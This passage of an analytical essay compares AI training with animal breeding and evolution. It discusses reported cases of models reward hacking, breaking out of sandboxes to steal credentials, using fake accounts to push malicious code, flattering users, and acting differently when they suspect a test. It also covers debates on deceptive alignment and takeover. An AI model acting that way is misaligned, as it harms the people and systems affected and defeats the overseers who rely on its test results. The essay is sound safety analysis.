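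Some of these failures were also easy to fix. Adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size tested. In another setting, where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, more explicit instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent without those instructions reached 84.3%. But each setting needed its own fix, and the researchers had to see the failure before they could write the instructions.

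These two experiments therefore resemble the hen case in their gap in measurement, but neither involved training the agents, so neither can show that selection caused the problem. The theory of social genetic effects would become relevant if developers started rewarding each agent for its own user's results in a shared setting. An agent that gained by harming the others' results would then score well, and training would strengthen whatever made it do so.

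### Cheating on the task

Reward hacking arises through the same mechanism as the evolved creatures that fell over and the program that returned an empty list. A model that finds a flaw in an automatic check scores well, so training makes it more likely to use the flaw again.

Models that learn to cheat in training can go on cheating outside it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a cybersecurity test that a set-up mistake had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of attempted cheating as minimum figures because its monitoring program may miss some cases. The collection of digital-evolution stories may also miss some.

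In AI training, unlike in the older cases, learning to cheat can affect behaviour well beyond the task. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive in other settings and tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. In a larger experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model about the size of the company's Opus models on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, then stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks.

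The same model seemed well behaved when the situation involved no obvious scoring. It had apparently learned to do almost anything for a high score, which is a narrower problem than the generally malicious behavior of the models trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale, where reward hacking on real coding tasks made their model more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

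These wider effects are best understood as a combination of two patterns. The model meets the criterion in an unwanted way, and a correlated change in its other behaviour follows. Sims's falling creatures could not have shown the second pattern, because they were made of a few blocks and had no other behaviour to change.

### Models that suspect a test

Ofria's organisms copied themselves slowly in the test environment and quickly everywhere else. AI developers now have reason to worry that their systems will also behave differently when tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for general readers. In 96% of runs of one pre-release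 test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure alone doesn't show that the tests are misleading. Measuring how much behaviour changes is more useful. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave models a task they could complete by cheating, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

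These results also matter for Mythos 5.2, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). But peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison with and without the sentence used only one task.

Anthropic looked for the same effect with tools that read a model's internal activity, using them to judge whether the model was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema also points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

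A language model that recognises tests closely resembles Ofria's organisms outwardly, but the cause may be different. His deletions favoured organisms that responded to the test's inputs. A language model may recognise tests because it is good at reading situations and tests often look artificial. It would then have the ability even if no one had selected for it.

Selection could still make hidden misbehaviour more common among the models that remain. For example, suppose a developer could produce 100 versions of a model, of which 60 behave well everywhere, 30 misbehave everywhere, and 10 misbehave only when they detect no sign of a test. If the developer discards every version that fails a recognisable test, 70 remain, and the share that misbehaves only outside tests rises from 10% to about 14%. Repeating the test would not remove those 10 versions. Something like this could happen if developers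 keep adjusting a model until it passes their evaluations, but none of these studies shows that it has.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company's first explanation, which a user reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

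This is the problem of weights in a selection index. In an invented example, the main reward gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The ratings are the same in both cases, and they don't change which answer wins as long as their share is below a third. Dairy breeders faced the same problem when they decided how much weight to give fertility.

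Some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the company's pre-release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

A few OpenAI testers felt a vague unease, but the company overruled them in favour of numbers that measured something else. This resembles the dairy industry before 2003, when farmers complained about infertile cows but there was no official national evaluation of fertility. The comparison with chicken producers is looser, because they had measurements of lameness and knowingly accepted it.

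The correction was much faster than anything in breeding. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday to reduce the harm, and on the Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could go back because it had kept the old model. Its customers could also see the problem and report it, unlike chickens harmed by breeding. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can't measure them precisely.

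### Whether the repairs have worked

Some newer models cheat less when researchers tempt them to. On a benchmark that peralice's group is still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming task that had flawed scoring and was not designed as a trap, and peralice thinks the model exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

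The lower rate on the benchmark may therefore come partly from better recognition of traps, and not only from better training.

Anthropic and AISI have disagreed over a similar question, whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. During an AISI evaluation in 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested and that newer ones behaved better.

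Dairy geneticists could check their misleading fertility figures against farm records. The equivalent check for AI is to compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use, where there is no test for it to recognise.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which is some reason for caution. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including an impossible task, and is repairing or removing training tasks that reward cheating.

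Changing the training tasks is the more fundamental fix because it alters what training rewards. An extra test is safer if developers use it only to find problems, because also training against its results risks repeating Ofria's first mistake.

### How often training goes wrong

Like the breeding cases, the AI incidents are a biased sample, because researchers write up surprising results and journalists report alarming ones. A few studies do give a total to compare the failures with.

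After finding the four security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and the search found no other case as serious. Most of the 481 million records probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the total is a poor base for calculating how often models break in when they can. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000 records in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three of the incidents, or about one for every 47,000 records. This is not a rate per opportunity either, because the search missed some relevant records, including those of the fourth incident, and nobody has counted the tests in which the model could reach an outside system.

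Schreiber and Goldstein come closer to measuring a failure rate for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models and found consistent misalignment in only two, both very large. Larger models were generally affected more (the correlation between size and severity was 0.67), so the risk for the largest systems may be higher than two in twelve. The risk from ordinary fine-tuning is probably lower, because researchers who study this effect choose training examples they expect to cause it.

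## Is AI training more like breeding than like natural selection?

Breeding and AI training go wrong in some of the same ways, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue from natural selection, an unsupervised process that produced people who use contraception. If training is closer to breeding, better evidence comes from the record of breeders who chose a trait, saw what other traits came with it and sometimes corrected them. Which comparison fits better depends on the feature being compared.

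| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | No one | The breeder | The developer |
| Who chooses the environment | No one | The breeder, until the animals are sold | The developer, until release |
| How changes arise | Chance mutation and reshuffling of genes | The same | Mostly by calculating a direction for each weight |
| Information in each step | A few bits for each parent that breeds | A few bits for each parent chosen | A correction for every weight |
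| Whether anyone can inspect and revise | No | Yes, between generations | Yes, at any point, and earlier versions survive |
| What the process shapes | A genome, which builds a brain that learns | The same | The network that does the thinking |

Breeding resembles AI training in who sets the criterion, who chooses the environment and whether anyone can revise the result. In the other three rows, breeding resembles natural selection, because a breeder only decides which animals mate, and their genes then combine as they would in the wild. With three rows on each side, counting them can't settle the question.

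Developers also have less control than the table suggests. They choose the training text, but nobody reads all of it, and it probably includes many stories about villains like those Vetter and colleagues found among web documents.

### Random and directed changes

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, analyses a puzzle that Richard Dawkins used to explain evolution. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each showing a letter, and opens on one particular phrase. Spinning every wheel at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase. Leaving each wheel alone once it showed the right letter would cut this to about ten minutes if the letters had to come right in order, or a minute and a half if any order would do. Random changes can therefore achieve a great deal if selection keeps the ones that work.

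Suppose that each wheel also indicated which way to turn it. You could then open the lock in at most 13 seconds by turning all the wheels at once, one letter a second. Gradient descent is most like this version, because it calculates, for every weight, which direction reduces the error. Arthur describes its changes as biased rather than random and offers selective breeding as the biological parallel. The parallel is loose, because a breeder chooses the parents but can't direct how their genes combine in a particular chick.

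Arthur also argues that this kind of cumulative selection doesn't need a population or reproduction, because it can work on a single lock. This answers one objection to comparing evolution with training a single network.

Gradient descent can also use much more information at each step than selective breeding. A breeder's choice of one cock out of twenty provides at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. A thousand words of ordinary text contain thousands of bits, which gradient descent can use to adjust all the weights at once.

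Reinforcement learning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is more like breeding than the earlier stage is, in two ways. If an automatic check marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, it supplies at most one bit of information per attempt. The attempts also vary by chance, because the network picks its words partly at random, and training then makes the successful ones more probable.

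*Direct From Darwin* (2026) discusses a formula, which it credits to Frank, that covers natural selection, gradient descent and several other methods:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

- θ is whatever the process changes, such as gene frequencies or weights, and Δθ is the change.
- f, the force, is the direction in which the score improves fastest.
- M, the metric, sets how far each part of θ moves in response.
- b is a consistent push from some other source, and ξ is random noise.

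If a gene variant has frequency p and a small advantage s, its frequency rises by about s × p(1 − p) per generation. Here s acts as the force and p(1 − p) as the metric, M. If s is 0.1, a variant with a frequency of 50% gains 2.5 percentage points, one with a frequency of 1% gains 0.1 points, and one that no animal carries gains nothing. In the simplest form of gradient descent, M is the step size η, which is the same for every weight. Training can therefore change any weight that affects the error, without a useful variant having to appear first.

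The formula weakens the contrast between random and directed change, because selection also moves a large population, on average, in the direction that improves the score. But it applies equally to breeding and natural selection. Only the source of the selection pressure differs, so the formula can't show which is the better comparison for AI training.

### MacAskill's list and the replies

The philosopher Will MacAskill made the case against the evolutionary comparison in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution was not trying to produce beings that would pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, he wrote, whereas developers are trying to produce AI that behaves well in them. He listed four further advantages that developers have:

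- They can watch how an AI behaves in a very wide range of situations, including ones they design to provoke failures.
- They can shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, instead of picking among random genomes.
- They can partly see what is going on inside it, using interpretability tools.
- They can train it away from a general desire to copy itself or gain power, which evolution rewarded intensely.

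Breeders have had the first and last of these advantages, at least in part, since they can test animals in different conditions and refuse to breed from the aggressive ones. They have never had the second, and before DNA testing they had little of the third. The breeding record is therefore a partial test of MacAskill's list, and the results are mixed. Layer companies could have tested hens in shared cages but moved them to single cages, which hid the violence. Once breeders tested related hens together, they could select against the violence.

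Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replied that MacAskill had misunderstood what the book uses evolution to show. On Gillen's reading, the comparison concerns a single training run and supports the claim that the link between what training rewards and what the resulting system wants is complicated and poorly understood. The advantages MacAskill describes mostly belong to the larger process in which people train a model, examine it and make changes.

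According to Gillen, the book deals with that larger process in separate premises, that some of the complications are hard to spot and that some are hard to fix. He accepted that MacAskill's list could count against those premises, but said the book's examples of strange behaviour in language models suggest that current methods of spotting and fixing problems don't work well. He also complained that MacAskill had ignored the hardest cases, which would appear only after an AI had reflected on its aims or built other AIs.

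One commenter replied that very few readers would take the book's comparison to cover only an uninterrupted run. The commenter argued that if it does, Yudkowsky and Soares needed to explain how it applies to real development, in which people examine intermediate results and adjust. Gillen thought a book for the general public could leave this out, because readers can work out for themselves that examining and adjusting won't be enough if behaviour reveals little about what has gone wrong and repairs often fail in new situations.

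Gillen's distinction also applies to breeding, so it is useful even if the book doesn't draw it clearly. Each generation of selection for milk alone tended to lower fertility, and people corrected this by comparing generations and changing the index. The record supports both the claim that a single round of selection often brings something unwanted and MacAskill's view that people outside the process can correct it, provided they measure the problem and care about it. People still disagree about how many of an AI's problems they could measure, and dairy breeding offers little guidance on that because a cow can't conceal her infertility.

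In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, grants that engineers have many tools evolution lacked, but doubts that these will be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He uses evolution to illustrate the kind of problem engineers face. He argues that a trained mind's final goals depend on its training target in complex ways, and that shallow fixes look convincing until they come under pressure. He mentions painstakingly built safeguards that fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

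Beak trimming limited the harm laying hens did by pecking each other, whereas family selection changed the behaviour itself, as Craig and Muir showed by keeping hens together with intact beaks. A similar test for AI is to remove a safeguard in a controlled setting and see what the model does, although the model may recognise that it is being tested.

MacAskill answered Bensinger that he too considers the risk of an AI takeover serious, and put it between 1% and 10%, but he objected to the book's near-certainty. He said that showing current safety work might be insufficient doesn't justify confidence that it will be, especially when future AI systems could help with that work.

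### Whether training should work better than breeding

The January 2026 essay that proposed breeding as the better comparison also argues that gradient descent should be a better method than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or a new combination of genes, while gradient descent can correct each weight on each training example. The essay therefore expects gradient descent to remove unwanted behaviour more efficiently than breeding removes, for example, a dog's attacks on strangers.

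The essay's second argument is that AI developers can try to use concepts a model has already learned. Nothing in a dog's genome represents what people want from an ideal companion, so breeders could only favour genes that happened to make dogs behave more like one. A language model can describe such a companion in detail because it has learned from human writing, and developers can try to connect that concept to the model's behaviour. The essay gives the example of models that recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and gently question it.

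Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his 2025 essay, similarly argues that natural selection could not have made humans directly desire genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. AI systems learn early what honesty and helpfulness mean, which he thinks makes these concepts more likely to shape what they want.

Both essays acknowledge that a system can understand a value without acting on it. A network trained only to predict text can imitate a villain even if it has memorised its developers' principles. The human concepts a network has learned can also make training go wrong more broadly, as with the toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found. Dog breeders don't face this problem because a dog has no existing concept of a villain for them to strengthen by accident.

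Finer corrections also have a drawback. Gradient descent optimizes whatever the score rewards, so if the score contains a mistake, a more efficient method will exploit it sooner. Dairy breeders had decades to notice falling fertility, whereas ChatGPT began flattering users after a single update. However, OpenAI reversed that update within days.

The essay also says breeders and developers completely control what they reward. They do control the score, but they often can't directly score the quality they want. The essay itself describes flattery as a conflict between two things developers train for, an assistant that people enjoy using and one that is good for them.

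The essay makes a better point when it compares criticising people for not maximising their genetic fitness with criticising a language model for not maximising its reward everywhere. On this view, selection and training both produce behaviour suited to particular situations, and there is no reason to expect either to produce a general drive for a high score. This is plausible as a general rule, but the model that Anthropic's researchers trained on tasks it could cheat on did seem to pursue a high score by almost any means.

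### Domestication and selfishness

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems are themselves subject to natural selection. They vary, some succeed better than others, and new versions resemble earlier ones. Even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier models, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods. Natural selection usually produces selfish animals, so Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to produce AI that deceives people and seeks power.

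Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs meet the same three conditions. Yet most dogs are meek, because people usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least don't breed from it. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from this broad definition but reaches a conclusion that follows only for blind selection, in which no one chooses.

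Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control of reproduction, the usual criterion in biology. By this standard AI is domesticated, since people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. It would become feral if systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, and they agree that Hendrycks's fears would then be justified. They add that an AI directing its own development would have escaped human control, but its evolution would still not be blind.

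Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army could select AI for its ability to kill, just as some breeders select dogs to fight. Boudry (2025), in an online essay with the same title as the paper, points out that even breeding for gentleness has limits. Cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle against slaughter after thousands of years of domestication.

Laying hens are the strongest evidence against relying on human control. People controlled every mating in the commercial strain that Craig and Muir tested, and its hens were still the most violent. The cause in that strain is uncertain, but social genetic effects can produce aggressive hens even if nobody wants them and no hen escapes.

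Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that neural networks are so hard to understand that selecting among them is effectively blind. They reply that for most of history, breeders knew nothing about the molecular basis of heredity either. Breeding sometimes went badly wrong as a result, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but breeders still chose which plants to keep. This is a good answer to the worry that AI will become selfish, but selection by people can still produce harmful traits that nobody intended.

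Another objection is that competition will force companies to neglect safety. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded it. Meat chickens are a less reassuring example. Their producers also competed for customers, but fast growth mostly harmed the birds, and lameness persisted. Airline passengers care about crashes because they are at risk themselves. AI can harm its users, who can complain or leave, but it can also harm strangers, such as an organisation whose systems an AI agent breaks into.

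*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends Boudry and Friederich's reasoning. It argues that people who select AI for usefulness should expect flattery rather than a wish to dominate, and that the main danger is that chatbots will confirm unhealthy or unrealistic beliefs. The flattering version of ChatGPT fits this prediction. But an AI could do serious harm without a wish to dominate, as the simulated attacks by Anthropic's cheating model suggest.

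Boudry and Friederich also leave aside instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Even if their case against Hendrycks is entirely right, it does not refute that argument.

### Selection for seeming obedient

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what Hendrycks set out to prove. They add that natural selection could be responsible for the selfishness only if each generation became slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

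Selection can favour deception even in a system that has no selfish goals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which ones receive resources. If deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's score on top of its real ability, selection favours deception as well as ability. Suppose one system has an ability worth 8 points and gains nothing from deception, while another has an ability worth 6 and gains 3 points by misleading its evaluators. The second scores higher, 9 to 8, although it is less capable.

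Harris suggests that purely objective criteria, with no human judgement, could reduce the risk. They would prevent systems from gaining by persuading a human judge, but they can also be flawed, as when GenProg's empty list passed an objective test.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines what happens when people penalise AI systems that pursue their own ends. If people can identify these systems without error, a strong enough penalty makes alignment the more successful strategy, even when it would otherwise put a system at a disadvantage. In practice, a system might only appear aligned, or copy itself through channels that people don't control.

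An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on detection. Suppose that in each period aligned systems multiply by 1.2 and self-directed ones by 1.5, and that the penalty subtracts 0.5. Openly self-directed systems then multiply by 1.0, so their share shrinks relative to aligned systems. If disguise lowers a self-directed system's multiplier by 0.1, disguised systems that escape the penalty multiply by 1.4. Starting from equal numbers, they outnumber aligned systems by almost five to one after ten periods. But if people catch and penalise more than 40% of the disguised systems in each period, the average multiplier for that group falls below 1.2, and aligned systems grow faster. Control of reproduction therefore helps even when detection is far from perfect, but without detection it can favour disguised systems.

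### Learning within a lifetime

Breeding and natural selection act on genomes, which shape a brain that then learns. In the Siberian foxes, selection delayed the onset of fear, which gave each pup more time to get used to people. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that does the thinking, so some researchers regard a person's learning as a closer comparison than either form of selection.

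Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher whom Barnett (2024) quotes in *Against most AI risk analogies*, rejects the usual lesson from contraception. He argues that every person learns afresh, so modern people, who have learned in modern conditions, resemble a new copy of the same system trained on different data. They are not a system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. In his view, their behaviour therefore can't show what an AI will do when it meets unfamiliar situations after training.

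Pope also stresses how little evolution influenced this learning. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, while evolution adjusts the population's genes once. Culture preserves some of what each person learns, but most of it is lost at death. Pope argues that developers could reproduce this arrangement only by creating a separate learner inside the training process, giving it vastly more computation than the process supervising it, and leaving it alone. He thinks no sensible developer would do this.

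There are reasonable replies to Pope's argument. Genes change slowly and still influence what people find rewarding, so the modern taste for sugar comes partly from ancestral conditions. After training has fixed their weights, language models still adapt to what they read in a conversation. If that adaptation corresponds to a lifetime of learning, the weights are more like a genome, and the evolutionary comparison becomes somewhat stronger. Critics have suggested that models reasoning at length about hard problems may already come close to the arrangement Pope considers absurd.

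*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* accepts that developers may tune a learning algorithm with an automatic search that tries many settings and keeps the best. It doesn't count this as evolution, because people still design most of the algorithm inside the search and can understand it. This is true of current algorithms, but understanding how a network learns is different from understanding what it has learned.

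Evolution could also correspond to the whole field of AI research, and a person's learning to the training of one model. The comment *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* considers this version, in which an AI's values could differ both from what scores well in training and from what its creators wanted. It argues that the gap between an AI's values and what its creators wanted will probably be much smaller than the gap between human values and genetic fitness.

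Developers write the scoring rule for AI training, much as breeders set their own standard. This makes breeding a closer comparison than human learning, because parents can praise and punish a child but can't choose what the child's brain finds rewarding. Cruelty and cheating sometimes feel good, as the January 2026 essay notes. The comparison with human learning is also weak because people rarely undergo a change as sweeping as emergent misalignment.

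Human learning is probably a better guide than breeding to how training changes a mind, since learning and training both adjust the system that does the thinking. Breeding is more useful for understanding what happens when people choose a measurable standard and apply it repeatedly, and it is closer than natural selection to how companies decide which models to keep.

### Whether to argue from comparisons at all

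Barnett thinks people should mostly stop using analogies to argue about AI risk. He objects that people choose an analogy for the picture it evokes, and that the picture is then mistaken for a model of how AI works. His example is a remark by Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, who compared training an AI with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that might attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. Either comparison can show that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. He would rather have detailed arguments about AI itself.

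One commenter replied that golden retrievers are the more selectively chosen example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and each took a long time. Barnett answered that researchers don't selectively breed chimpanzees, whereas gradient descent does select AI for good behaviour. He considers breeding much closer to AI training than taking an animal from the wild is, but he was not proposing breeding as a replacement analogy.

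Another commenter questioned whether Barnett had a real alternative to reasoning by comparison, since nobody can study AI systems that don't exist yet. Barnett based his own forecast on what he called a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which the commenter saw as another comparison, but an unstated one.

Barnett's advice is easier to follow now than when he wrote in January 2024, because researchers can measure how training on insecure code changes a model's other answers. A genetic correlation between milk and fertility adds nothing to those measurements. For current models, direct evidence should usually outweigh any analogy.

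Comparisons can still help researchers decide what to measure. The history of caged laying hens is a reason to test AI agents in teams if customers will use them in teams, even though the failures that Srinivasan and colleagues found had a different cause from the hens' violence.

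## Would breeding for friendliness hold in minds more capable than their breeders?

Breeders have always been smarter than their animals. People who build very capable AI may lose that advantage, so the friendliness of dogs and foxes could be a poor guide to how such AI will behave. Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much of the case for AI risk, thinks the comparison with breeding is still fairly encouraging. He first argued this in an online discussion in 2018 and returned to it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022).

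### Christiano's argument in 2018 and 2022

The 2018 discussion was about Yudkowsky's comparison between AI training and human evolution. Christiano objected, as MacAskill did later, that AI developers try to make aims hold up in new circumstances, while natural selection involved no such effort. He thought the comparison showed that training can fail to produce the intended goal, but not how hard it is to produce. Even with the methods of 2018, he wrote, developers would train an AI in situations where the intended goal and similar goals call for different actions, and in situations that looked unsupervised. They would also try to find out what the AI was expecting and use what they learned to design harder situations.

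Christiano also thought developers could aim for corrigibility, which he considered easier than a precise goal. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let the people in charge correct it, retrain it or switch it off. He compared training for it to breeding an animal for docility, which should be much easier than breeding it to care about one particular complicated thing. He saw a reasonable chance that people could already breed docile superhumans with basic methods.

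An exchange in *The Standard Analogy* helps explain why the choice of target matters. The pessimist supposes that humanity's survival depends on getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, which means only about one possible set of goals in 10³⁰ would be good enough. The pessimist also thinks that making AI act more like a human supplies at most a few of those bits. The optimist suspects that more sets of goals would be good enough. If docility took only 20 bits to specify, about one set in a million would do. Nobody has measured either number, but Christiano's 2018 argument works only if docility takes fairly few bits to specify.

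In the 2022 version, a thought experiment, Christiano imagines people actively breeding humans for corrigibility and friendliness. He thinks the descendants would quite likely have both qualities across the range of behaviour humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully and without interruption, the breeding would plausibly stop working only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

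Christiano therefore expects the method to fail eventually, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about how soon. He calls the lesson from breeding "much more tentative" than the one Yudkowsky draws from evolution, and gives little argument for it. One commenter who agreed with almost everything else in the essay was "pretty uncertain" about what such a programme would produce. Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky, at the start of the essay, that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity.

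### What the argument requires

The human breeding programme would work only under several conditions:

- The breeders can tell friendly candidates from those who only seem friendly.
- Friendliness carries over, so that children slightly more capable than their parents usually have it too.
- Capability rises in small steps, with selection at every step.
- The people in charge are friendly themselves, and nearly as capable as those they are judging.

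Christiano defended the last condition in 2018. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares tend to imagine an overseer far less intelligent than the AI it oversees. He found this unreasonable because developers will have, or could choose to train, a slightly less intelligent AI before they have an extremely intelligent one, and an even less intelligent one before that. Each could help guide the training of the next. Christiano also hoped to make the overseer smarter than the system in training through amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into parts and gives them to copies of an existing AI. But he thought an overseer slightly less smart than the system might be enough.

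Suppose that in a chain of overseers, each generation passes friendliness to the next with a probability of 99%. The chance that friendliness survives 50 steps is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With a probability of 99.9% at each step, it is about 95%. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps, so it helps only if it cuts the chance of failure at each step by more than half. This assumes that every failure is permanent, which is too pessimistic if the overseers can notice a mistake and go back to an earlier model.

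Small steps can also follow each other quickly. If a human trait had a heritability of 0.5 and breeders selected with an intensity of 1, the average would rise by half a standard deviation per generation. A rise of five standard deviations would take ten generations, or about 250 years, which is plenty of time to notice a problem. Christiano expects AI to change much faster. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* predicts little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones, and years or possibly months between AI having a large impact on the world and the world becoming unrecognisable. He hopes that AI will speed up safety research by about as much as it speeds up everything else.

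*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* similarly argues that anyone breeding dogs up to superintelligence would have a long time to correct their aims along the way. The equivalent for AI would be to improve a model's character and abilities together, stopping often to check its character. According to the essay, companies may already do something like this by alternating between character training and abilities training.

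### Candidates who learn to pass the test

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objects that the people in Christiano's programme might learn to game its measurements, which could make the whole programme go wrong. They would soon work out that friendly people get to have children, whereas a fox doesn't know why someone is offering it food and recording its behaviour.

Boudry and Friederich called Hendrycks's argument circular because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. This objection doesn't answer Kosoy. Humans already differ in how selfish they are, so Christiano's breeders would start with some selfish candidates, who would have a reason to pretend otherwise. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect that a selfish AI that understood its situation would undermine its own domestication.

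An AI could also behave well for show without being selfish in the ordinary sense. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano described two ways this could happen. A model trained to get high ratings in many situations might learn to seek the ratings themselves. Once it was capable enough, the surest way to get them might be to take control of the rating process. Alternatively, a model might end up with a goal unrelated to ratings. If it understood that it was in training, it would have reasons to do what people wanted, but only until it could tell that training was over.

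In the second case, the model might have almost any motive. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* accepts that, at some level of capability, a very wide range of motives would produce good behaviour in training, because an AI keeps its influence by behaving well. This argument avoids the charge of circularity, but it doesn't explain why training would produce an unwanted motive.

The arithmetic of breeding shows what gaming would do to the programme even if nobody set out to deceive. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of real friendliness, F, skill at seeming friendly, G, and luck. Breeding from the highest scorers changes real friendliness by

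R(F) = i × [σ²(F) + σ(FG)] / σ(P)

Here i is the selection intensity, σ²(F) is the genetic variance of friendliness, σ(FG) is the genetic covariance between friendliness and the skill, and σ(P) is the standard deviation of the scores. The formula has the same form as the one for hens in shared cages. In the table, i is 1 and the variance of luck is 20. In the first row, the genetic variance is 64 for friendliness and 16 for the skill. The other two rows swap these values, and in the last row the covariance is −20.

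| Change per generation | Real friendliness | Skill at seeming friendly | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores mostly reflect friendliness | +6.4 | +1.6 | +8.0 |
| Scores mostly reflect skill | +1.6 | +6.4 | +8.0 |
| The same, and skilled candidates tend to be less friendly | −0.5 | +5.7 | +5.2 |

These invented numbers illustrate why rising scores would be poor evidence of success. The breeders would see the same improvement in the first two rows and a sizeable one in the third, even though real friendliness is falling there. A programme that also bred for intelligence might move from the first row towards the others, because cleverer candidates would be better at working out what the testers wanted.

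Christiano's partial answer is that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous, for example by examining AI systems that change their outward behaviour to look more aligned than they are. An overseer nearly as clever as the AI it oversees would also be harder to fool than fox farm staff would be if their foxes could think like people.

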